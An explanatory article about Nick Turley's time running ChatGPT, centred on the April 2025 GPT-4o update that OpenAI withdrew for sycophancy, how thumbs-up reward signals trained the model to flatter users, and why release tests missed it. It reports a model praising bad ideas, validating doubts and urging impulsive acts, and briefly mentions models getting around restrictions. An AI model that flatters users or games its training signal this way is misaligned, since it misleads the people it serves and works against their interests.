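# Nick Turley on ChatGPT's behavior, the 2025 sycophancy rollback and user wellbeing

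## Who is Nick Turley, and what was he trying to build?

Nick Turley was the head of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from its release in November 2022 until May 2026. A profile in The Information describes him as one of the key managers responsible for the product's look and feel. OpenAI began as a research lab and now sells AI to consumers, businesses and software developers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, is its public face. By August 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. Turley was one of the people who had to explain problems with its behavior, such as when an update in April 2025 made it flatter its users.

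Turley gives the fullest account of his career in *Nick Turley*, a long August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast. *Inside ChatGPT*, by the host, Rachitsky, dates the recording to the day before OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model. Turley started university as a philosophy major, took one programming class because he liked logic, and ended up studying computer science as well. His senior thesis asked whether and why rational people can disagree. He finds that useful now that people with very different values have opinions about how his product should behave. He went on to product jobs at Dropbox, the file-storage company, and Instacart, the grocery-delivery service.

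In 2022 Turley wrote to Joanne Jang at OpenAI, hoping to get off the waitlist for DALL·E, the company's image generator. She agreed on the condition that he interview for a job. The lab had no clear role for a product person, and as he remembers it, his first task was something like fixing the blinds. Then he sent out confidentiality agreements, asked what they were for, and learned that they were for talking to users. From there he gradually moved into product work.

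On 15 May 2026 OpenAI reorganized its product teams and moved Turley off ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, which drew on Wired's reporting, reports that Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took over product strategy. Ashley Alexander, a former Instagram vice president, took over consumer products, and Turley went to the enterprise division. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's former head of applications, left in July, and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, left in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). The move to enterprise is still Turley's last reported one. He made his statements about how ChatGPT should treat people while he was in charge of it, and they don't bind whoever runs it now.

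### The demo that OpenAI meant to shut down

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI mainly sold software developers access to its models, which they built into their own apps. Turley had joined to help with that business, and he describes two frustrations with it. Every model change broke everyone's apps, so experiments were slow, and OpenAI heard end users' opinions second-hand, through the developers. Around the time GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI decided it wanted a product consumers would use directly.

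The work started as an informal hackathon. The volunteers included someone from the supercomputing team who had once built an iPhone app and a researcher who had written some server code. They all wanted to build some version of what they called a super assistant, and they started with specialized ones, such as a bot that would call into meetings and a coding tool. Testers wanted to use each one for other things. After a couple of months, the team grew impatient and decided to release something open-ended, mainly to find out what people would do with it.

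OpenAI released ChatGPT ten days after deciding to ship it, Turley says in the interview. The hackathon had happened much earlier, and the research behind the chat format had taken far longer. In his show notes, Rachitsky credits the hackathon team with shipping ChatGPT in ten days, which makes the process sound faster than it was.

The team planned to name the product "Chat with GPT-3.5", after the model it ran on, until the night before launch. (Mayne's *My interview with the team who made ChatGPT* gives the same working name.) Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the OpenAI Podcast in July 2025 that the team was still deciding that night whether to launch at all. The first version kept no history of past chats. It was free and had no waitlist, which was new for an OpenAI release, and Turley thinks both choices mattered a lot. Developers had already had access to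 GPT-3.5 for at least six months, so he thinks anyone could have built something like it.

The plan was to release the demo just before the holidays, look at the data afterward and wind it down. Turley first assumed that the usage dashboard was broken, then that the demo had gone viral and interest would die down. Then he noticed that people kept coming back, and he couldn't say why.

Turley told this story almost three years later, and he had benefited most from what happened, so his account may not be fully reliable. But the name "Chat with GPT-3.5" strongly suggests that the team didn't expect the product to be a hit.

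### Learning after release

Turley concluded from the experience that a company has to release a language model, watch how people use it, and then fix the problems, a principle he repeated in nearly every answer he gave Rachitsky. He reasoned that developers of ordinary software know what it does before release and only have to learn whether people will like it, while developers of a language model don't fully know what it does, because many of its abilities show up only when large numbers of people try things. He applied the principle to both "the utility" and "the risks", and the risks matter more for what came later.

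There is fairly good evidence that Turley was trying to make ChatGPT useful. In the weeks after launch, he filled his calendar with fifteen-minute user interviews. He normally stops interviewing once he can predict what the next person will tell him, but with ChatGPT he never could. He hired a data scientist, and the team built classifiers, programs that sort conversations by topic without an employee reading them. He also went through TikTok comment threads where thousands of people shared ways to use ChatGPT. He had always thought of it as a tool for work and work-like chores such as taxes. He realized only a few months before he gave the interview how many people were talking to it about their marriages and feelings.

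The argument is shakier for risks. A week or so later, Turley discussed one example with The Verge's Alex Heath. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, Heath recounts that OpenAI had let people who shared a chat also make it discoverable through Google. Users had to opt in, but some seem to have done so without understanding what it meant, and fairly intimate conversations became searchable. OpenAI withdrew the feature. Turley concluded that a product with this many users has to allow for people who tick a box by accident. That's sensible, but the problem didn't emerge from unpredictable model behavior, and an ordinary review before launch could have raised it. "We only learn after we ship" is true of what a new model can do, but it can also become an excuse for things that nobody examined.

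Turley told Rachitsky that new frontier models need a slow, rigorous safety process, including red-teaming (people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave), a system card (a published report on the model's tests and risks) and advice from outsiders, but that everything else should move fast. In the same interview he insisted that the model is the product and said he dreamed of updating it daily, or even hourly, the way other companies update software. It can be hard to decide which approach a change needs. A change to an existing model's tone, like the April 2025 update, falls somewhere between a new frontier model and a routine product change such as a new button.

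### How a company shapes and tests a chatbot

Some vocabulary is necessary before going further, because Turley's explanations lean on it.

A language model first learns to predict text. At that stage it continues whatever text it is given, so a request to summarize an article may produce more of the article. *Post-training* teaches the model to respond to requests. In the standard recipe, people first write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to estimate which answer a person would prefer. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Turley traces ChatGPT to an early form of this work, which OpenAI called instruction following and later extended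 to conversations of many turns.

The procedure makes a model better at producing answers that people prefer when they see them. Those answers are usually also accurate and useful, but the scoring doesn't guarantee it.

Post-training also shapes a model's *personality*, its tone and manner (warm, blunt, jokey) as distinct from its abilities. OpenAI has a Model Behavior team for this, and a public document, the Model Spec, that sets out how the company intends its models to behave. Turley calls the result "vibes", and he thinks ordinary users notice them far more than benchmark scores.

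Companies check a model in two main ways. An *eval* is a fixed set of test cases with a description of what a good answer looks like, which the company can run before anyone outside sees the model. Turley started writing these before he knew the term, by listing the ideal behavior for various uses. An *A/B test* comes later and involves real users. The company randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one, then compares what the two groups do, such as how often they click thumbs-up or how many return the next week. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the version. But an A/B test measures only what the company counts, and only for as long as the test runs, so a two-week test will record an answer as a success if it pleases someone today and harms them in three months.

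The number Turley watched most closely was *retention*, the share of people who still use a product weeks or months after they start. Rachitsky asked him about figures others had circulated, around 90 percent after one month and 80 percent after six. Turley wouldn't confirm them, though he called the real numbers exciting and agreed that retention had improved over time, which is rare. He roughly estimated that a third of the improvement came from better models, including better personality, another third from features with a research component, such as web search and memory, and the rest from ordinary product work, such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. By his account, then, a model's personality helps bring people back.

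### The super assistant

Turley told both interviewers that the original aim was the super assistant rather than a chatbot, and the code is still labeled "SA Server" after that name. In his interview with Rachitsky, he compared ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the text-only system that ran personal computers before Windows, because it works but the proper version doesn't exist yet.

Turley described that proper version by what ChatGPT lacked in August 2025. It should know what the user is trying to achieve, so that nobody has to explain their situation from scratch each time. It should be able to act, and eventually do whatever "a smart, empathetic human with a computer" could do. It should also get to know the user over time. Turley said that if he became Rachitsky's intern, he would be a general intelligence with plenty of context and the power to act, but he still wouldn't be much use at first because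 the two of them would have no working relationship. OpenAI had begun to build this with memory, which lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to the next. The aim is for people to come to think of it as *their* AI.

Turley was uneasy about the word "assistant". He said it suggests a "very personified human thing" and that few people outside Silicon Valley management have ever had one. He found it almost dystopian to imagine using all software by talking to a chatbot, and hoped ChatGPT would instead produce whatever interface a task needs, such as a spreadsheet for data or a small web app for planning a trip with friends. A strategy document that surfaced in the antitrust case against Google, and that he confirmed to Heath he had written, described the ambition to become people's interface to the internet. His aims were in some tension, because he didn't want users to feel they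 were talking to a person, yet he wanted them to build a relationship with the product and praised GPT-5 for feeling "a bit more human".

Turley's condition for all of this was that the user stays "in the driver's seat". When ChatGPT works as an agent, carrying out a task by itself, users can watch what it does. Turley compared this to the screen in a Waymo driverless taxi that shows the surrounding cars: hardly anyone watches it the whole time, but it makes passengers feel that they know what is going on. ChatGPT also asks before it takes certain steps, which he admitted is a little annoying. Asking lets users veto a step, while the screen mostly gives them a feeling of control, which they can have with very little actual control. Turley himself used the word "feeling" for what he was after.

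OpenAI took a step toward the super assistant on 25 September 2025 with Pulse, a feature that does research without being asked and presents the results as cards. It draws on past chats and, if the user connects them, on email and calendar. Platformer reproduced a sample card that offered a traveler a guide to Heathrow airport and dinner ideas. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* called the feature a move from answering questions to "a proactive assistant that works on your behalf", and warned that it might, for instance, offer tips for a project the user had already finished.

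This time the promise of control came from Simo, then Turley's superior, who wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that feedback would steer Pulse and that users would always stay in control. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) questioned whether people would want Pulse. Some users already complained that ChatGPT's memory felt intrusive, and Pulse might lead them to share even more about themselves. That objection applies to a central part of Turley's design, since an assistant needs personal information to know someone's goals, and the more it knows, the more harm a mistake or leak can do.

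Pulse covered knowing and remembering better than acting, which came in 2026. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Work. Carey's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Work Promises Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes it as carrying out workplace tasks for hours at a time and connecting to services such as Google Drive and Slack. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities in September, and puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion. So the product has moved roughly where Turley wanted it to go, and some of the largest steps came after he had left it.

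### Hallucinations and the "second opinion"

An assistant that acts on someone's behalf needs to get its facts right. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state something false as confidently as they state everything else. Heath told Turley that hallucinations kept him, as a journalist, from using ChatGPT more, and asked whether the hallucination rate could ever reach zero.

Turley replied that he used to think not, but GPT-5 had made him more hopeful. He was now confident that OpenAI would solve the problem eventually, though not in the next quarter. In the meantime he was relying on search. He argued that the right product is a language model connected to "ground truth", meaning web pages for the public and a company's own records for business customers, so that there is something to check an answer against. This surely helps, but web pages can be wrong, and a model can misread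 an accurate one.

Turley distinguished between very reliable and completely reliable because people treat the two so differently. He said OpenAI would keep advising people to double-check ChatGPT's answers until it is "provably more reliable than a human expert on all domains", and he expected them to use it as a second opinion rather than as their main source of facts. Under that standard, the advice would remain even if ChatGPT were more reliable than doctors on medicine but still less reliable than lawyers on law. Asked whether the advice might be gone within a year, he said he would like that but had learned not to make one-year predictions.

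Turley's advice to treat ChatGPT as a "second opinion" assumes that users can get a first one. In the same weeks, he was arguing that OpenAI should run toward medical questions and personal crises instead of refusing them, partly because ChatGPT could help people who have no one else to talk to. Those people may not have a doctor, lawyer or friend who can check its answers. He can hold both positions, but the "second opinion" advice is a weaker safeguard for these users, where the stakes are highest.

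Heath, citing OpenAI's own documentation, said that about one in ten GPT-5 responses could contain a hallucination. Turley didn't dispute this and called the model a huge improvement on its predecessors. The figure dates from August 2025 and applies only to GPT-5. OpenAI has released several models since, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*), and the figure doesn't show how often those models err.

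## What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, and what did Turley say should change?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and within days decided to withdraw the update because of its *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with people at the cost of truth or users' own interests. Turley was overseeing the update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

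### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Altman announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. This was more serious, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

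By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) dates Altman's promise to undo the changes to that day. Late that night, as a stopgap, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

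Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says it was one from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was one from late March 2025, known inside the company as GG. The March version fits better with OpenAI's statement that it went back to the "previous" GPT-4o. If OpenAI did restore GG, the rollback only partly solved the problem, because GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman complained were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. So ChatGPT's default model stayed somewhat sycophantic until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

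### How training came to reward flattery

For each update, OpenAI's engineers develop many small adjustments to post-training, test them separately, and combine the promising ones into one model. In the scoring stage of training, OpenAI combines several *reward signals* and decides how much each one counts. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it.

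The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings then made the model more agreeable. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

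Small differences in scores can be enough to favor flattery, as this invented example shows. Suppose people show ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw, while a flattering one praises the plan and barely mentions it. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 7.0 out of 10 and the flattering one 6.6. Users slightly prefer the flattering answer, with 56 in 100 giving it a thumbs-up, compared with 50 in 100 for the candid one. The thumbs signal therefore scores the flattering answer 5.6 and the candid one 5.0.

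| Weight on main signal / thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 80% / 20% | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 50% / 50% | 6.0 | 6.1 |

At equal weights, the flattering answer scores a tenth of a point higher. Training then repeatedly makes that kind of answer more likely. A model that started out flattering one user in ten could end up flattering most of them, even though nobody in the example wanted a sycophantic model and flattery got only six extra thumbs-up per hundred users. Real training usually has limits, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the shift may be less complete.

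OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The thumbs signal is the best-supported cause. OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in its first postmortem, and the Times' sources said the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI hasn't shown that the update would have been fine without that signal.

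### Do people actually prefer flattery?

The explanation depends on users rewarding flattery at least a little, and experiments mostly support that. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was picked by 54.6 percent, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference. This preference held across topics and regardless of which system people had tried first.

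When explaining their choice, people who chose the sycophantic system were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So a thumbs-up can mean that a user felt understood, when the company hopes it means that the response helped.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones. In both, participants rated sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. The second figure reflects only what participants said they would do, but it suggests that judging models by how many users return would also favor sycophantic models.

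The newest evidence is more mixed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary baseline model with an "objective" persona and two degrees of sycophancy. The baseline got the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), ahead of both sycophantic versions, and flattery didn't make conversations longer. People clearly disliked the objective persona, which scored only 3.76 and 3.73 and which they also found less respectful. Whether people prefer flattery may therefore depend a lot on the alternative, and a company might be able to please users perfectly well without it. Still, the invented example required only a slight preference for flattery, and the other two studies found a stronger one.

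### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its offline evals of things like math, coding and general usefulness generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance (when a user depends on ChatGPT for comfort or company to a degree that may harm them), but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

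OpenAI then ran A/B tests, and the small share of users who tried the new model liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way, and that a version called HH stood out. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy, because a model that had learned to flatter would tend to pass them. The tests counted thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn those clicks.

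The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them said this one felt "slightly off". OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few subjective complaints. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The Times investigation confirms the outline of this story and makes it look worse. OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may both be true if the team discussed the problem without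 formally objecting, but in that case OpenAI had no good process for acting on a correct warning. The article doesn't identify who made the final decision or which side Turley took.

The episode also fits poorly with Turley's principle that a company learns what a model does only after releasing it. Some of his colleagues had noticed the problem beforehand, and the risk was well known outside the company. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Anthropic showed in 2023 that models trained to predict human preferences often rate well-written sycophantic answers above more accurate ones. OpenAI learned from the release how strongly the public would react, but it could have found the flattery before the release with a test that already existed elsewhere.

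### What Turley added to the company's account

Turley discussed the incident publicly at least twice that summer, first in July with Mark Chen on the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025). Chen explained the cause, saying that OpenAI trains the model to answer in ways that would get more thumbs-up, and that this can produce sycophancy "if balanced incorrectly". He also said that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and that most people hadn't noticed, which may help explain why average A/B test scores looked fine.

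Turley talked about incentives instead. He argued that ChatGPT is a practical tool, that people should need less time with it as it improves, and that OpenAI therefore doesn't try to maximize time spent. The company does care whether people return months later, which he takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT valuable. He admitted that good incentives don't guarantee good results, and said he was proud of how the company had responded.

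Turley briefly explained the cause on Lenny's Podcast, in the interview recorded on 6 August. He said the update made the model more likely to tell people things that sound good in the moment. For example, it might tell someone that they're totally right and should break up with their boyfriend, which he called "really dangerous". He referred listeners to OpenAI's postmortem for more detail. When the host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked how to balance supporting people against agreeing with everything they believe, Turley returned to incentives. He said OpenAI's mission and business model help it judge whether a bad behavior is a bug or was designed in, and that this one was a bug.

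Turley said almost nothing about the cause that OpenAI had not published in the spring. He did not mention in either answer that the company had released the update despite testers' doubts, though OpenAI had already admitted this. He added the argument about incentives and the claim that OpenAI now measures sycophancy "with every release".

The incentives argument doesn't fit this case very well. A company with no interest in long sessions can still train a sycophantic model, because thumbs-up clicks reward pleasing answers even in short conversations. Turley may be right that nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be sycophantic, but the training signal could make it so anyway.

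### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The claim about measurement is easier to check. It was one of several promises OpenAI made on 2 May, the most concrete of which was to add sycophancy tests to the release process. OpenAI clearly did this for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores for answers to realistic conversations, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophancy was less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

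That looks like a real improvement, but OpenAI used its sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so GPT-5 had been trained to do well on something close to the offline test. The figures from real use are better evidence, but OpenAI called them preliminary and published only the relative drop, so outsiders can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after.

OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, includes no sycophancy score among its safety tests. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, doesn't mention one either. OpenAI may well still run the tests, since in March 2026 it mentioned sycophancy among the things it assesses separately. But outsiders can't use these cards to verify Turley's claim about "every release".

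OpenAI also promised to let behavior problems, including personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good. Later evidence shows some progress on related problems, but it doesn't show OpenAI holding back a model for being too flattering. By November 2025, OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely, but the company introduced those after a security incident, to deal with models that get around restrictions.

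OpenAI faced a similar decision with the August 2026 update, after Turley had left ChatGPT. One of its offline tests simulates long conversations with difficult users and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with safety policy. On self-harm, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the model it was replacing, and OpenAI acknowledged that the drop was statistically significant. It released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad responses in live experiments. OpenAI had better evidence than in April 2025, since this time it was looking for harmful answers rather than asking whether people liked the model. But it again gave more weight to a reassuring live test than to a warning from before release, which is the kind of decision it had promised to be more careful about.

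The same card is evidence that OpenAI kept another promise, to explain even incremental updates and their known limitations. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle. In August 2026, it published a card for a revision of existing models and included the self-harm result.

Two other promises are hard to check from outside. OpenAI said it would give more weight to hands-on testing in its final decisions, which only its employees can observe. It also said it might let volunteers try updates early "in some cases", so an update without such a trial wouldn't break the promise.

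### Can a public rulebook tell a bug from a feature?

OpenAI also promised to test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec, which it first published in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* describes a much longer, 63-page version with stronger guidance against sycophancy. That version dates from 12 February 2025, ten weeks before the April update. It says the assistant should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant", and should push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests.

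The Spec contains a few hard rules, which users can't override, and many defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults. It also distinguishes tone, which a model may adjust to fit the conversation, from truthfulness, which it should abandon only on explicit instruction. So a user who likes warmth should get a warmer tone, but not more praise for a bad business plan.

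Turley argued for publishing the spec for the model's behavior on the OpenAI Podcast in July 2025. He dislikes secret instructions that steer a model. With a public spec, he argued, someone who sees odd behavior can look it up. If the behavior violates the spec, it's a bug. If the spec calls for it, critics know whom to blame. If the spec is unclear, OpenAI can make it more specific.

The April update is a good test of Turley's argument because OpenAI's public Spec already told the model not to flatter users, and the model did it anyway. The argument holds up, within limits. Anyone could have read the rule in the Spec that weekend, so OpenAI couldn't plausibly claim that it had wanted a flatterer. Without a public rule, the company could have presented the new personality as a matter of taste.

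But the rule didn't prevent the flattery or stop the release, and users noticed something was wrong without it. OpenAI had written the rule down without building a test to enforce it, and admitted in its second postmortem that stating goals isn't enough without strong evaluations. The word "bug" is also a bit too comfortable. It describes the model's behavior fairly, but OpenAI deliberately released the update despite its testers' doubts, and the Model Spec has no rules about how the company should make such decisions.

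OpenAI's later description of the Spec complicates Turley's three categories. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so a model that breaks a rule may not have had the relevant training yet. When training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the model or the Spec. In principle, it could turn a bug into a feature by rewriting the rule, though people could see the change because the Spec is public.

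Outsiders also need to know how often a model breaks a rule, because a single bad answer, such as the one about a cereal cafe, proves little. Guo and Wolfe (2026) began to measure this in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They and their colleagues at OpenAI wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 points in the Spec, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each model's answers from 1 to 7, counting a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82 percent and GPT-5.3 Instant 84 percent. Some of the rise comes from changes to the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn against relying too heavily on the absolute scores, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up in real use. With fewer than three prompts per point on average, the tests could easily miss a small increase in sycophancy in another model.

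## Why did removing GPT-4o cause a backlash, and who should choose ChatGPT's personality?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and its other older models from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic in the company's own tests. It was also better at coding and often faster. But the launch set off a user backlash that Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the largest in OpenAI's history, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

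### What users had lost

Before GPT-5, people could pick a model from a menu with names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, considered the menu notoriously bad because many people stayed on GPT-4o, the default, and never saw what newer models could do. GPT-5 automatically selected either a fast model or a slower *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before answering, based on each question.

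Some of the protest was about work. Willison noticed early on that automatic model selection made answers less predictable for experienced users, since switching models can change an answer a lot.

Much of the rest of the backlash was about companionship. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." Others found GPT-5 cold, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend. On OpenAI's forum, a post titled *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't* described GPT-4o as a lifeline for people struggling with loneliness, trauma or depression.

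Posts like these show how strongly some people felt, but not how many felt that way. Altman gave a rough estimate on 14 August, when he, Turley and Lightcap took questions from ten reporters at a dinner in San Francisco. He said that "way under" 1 percent of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. With 700 million weekly users, 1 percent would be 7 million people, and a tenth of that would be 700,000.

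The estimate also leaves out most of the people who may have missed GPT-4o. Barchart's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Is Very Worried* quotes Altman distinguishing people who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT from "hundreds of millions of other people" who didn't, but had got used to it supporting and validating them. That validation is close to what OpenAI had been trying to reduce since the April update. So when users asked for GPT-4o's warmth back, some were probably asking for its flattery too, knowingly or not.

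### Turley's reasons

Turley explained the decision to Heath on 12 August, five days after the launch. He said it "definitely wasn't a cost thing" and that the aim was simplicity. He argued that having to choose a model for each question overwhelms the average user, and that people come to ChatGPT for a product, not a set of models. OpenAI had kept the old models on its $200-a-month Pro plan because it expected power users to want them. Turley said the company's mistake was not realizing how many power users were on cheaper plans.

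There is good evidence that the old menu kept people from using reasoning models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* reports that the share of free users who used them rose from less than 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan from 7 to 24 percent. But simplicity doesn't explain why OpenAI would remove the older models instead of hiding them. A switch in the settings would have kept the menu out of most people's way, and Turley announced one after people complained.

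Cost is harder to rule out. Turley acknowledged that old models cost money to run, and Altman warned around the same time of a "severe capacity challenge". Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* criticized OpenAI for restoring GPT-4o only to subscribers, which left out many vulnerable users. None of this disproves Turley's account of the original decision, since Altman linked the shortage to new demand for reasoning models. But cost does seem a likely reason free users didn't get GPT-4o back.

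Turley was also surprised by how attached people were to one particular model, though he said OpenAI had long worried about people relying too much on AI. He said that when people called ChatGPT their only and best friend, that didn't feel like something he had wanted to build, and he called it a "side effect". That side effect was fairly predictable, because he also wanted people to think of ChatGPT as *their* AI.

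Usage was growing well despite the protests, so OpenAI had no reason to restore GPT-4o based on metrics alone. Turley said that data may not capture how power users feel, and that chasing short-term metrics usually ruins a product. That sounds like a lesson from April, when OpenAI trusted good metrics over its testers' doubts, but this time listening to people meant bringing back the more sycophantic model.

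### The promise of notice

Turley told Heath he would love to keep GPT-4o if there was no major reason to retire it. He wouldn't commit to a date, but he promised that if OpenAI ever retired the model, it would tell people when and how, as it already did for developers and enterprise customers. Heath (2025) published the promise the next day in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*.

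On 29 January 2026, while Turley was still running ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from the product on 13 February. Turley had promised advance notice without saying how much, so 15 days met his promise, though only barely.

OpenAI has often given users more notice before retiring a model than it gave for GPT-4o, the one people were most attached to. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company planned to keep GPT-5 available for three months after GPT-5.1 replaced it. In May 2026 it gave users of GPT-4.5 30 days and users of o3, a reasoning model, 90 days. Some business customers also kept GPT-4o longer than individuals did. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could use it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular purpose.

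OpenAI justified the retirement by arguing that newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI didn't make clear in its announcement which users it counted. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so if the 0.1 percent covers all users, the share among those who had the choice was much higher. Using Turley's figures from August 2025, 0.1 percent of 700 million users is 700,000 people, or 3.5 percent of about 20 million subscribers. This calculation is rough, because the 700 million is a weekly figure and both numbers were several months old by the time of the announcement.

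Users protested again. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) describes many of them grieving on Reddit. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published three days before the retirement, reports that some tried to build replacements. This is awkward for a company worried about attachment, because people who move to a homemade companion probably lose the safeguards OpenAI builds into ChatGPT.

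### A simple default and a choice of tone

Turley wanted to handle differing tastes the way Apple's macOS does. Most people find macOS simple, but anyone can change almost everything in its settings. He wanted ChatGPT to be simple for "the 90 percent" while giving a vocal minority the full list of models. He normally hates adding a setting just because people can't agree, but he thought opinions about GPT-4o and GPT-5 were polarized enough to justify one.

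He was more excited about letting people choose a personality. OpenAI had just released an early version with a few preset styles. Turley's favorite was Robot, but he suspected many people would want something warmer. If they missed GPT-4o for its manner, OpenAI might be able to give them that without keeping the old model.

The macOS comparison works well for someone who wants a particular model for coding, but less well for someone who feels they have lost a friend, because that person isn't asking for more settings. Most people never change a default, so under this arrangement OpenAI still picks the personality that most users get.

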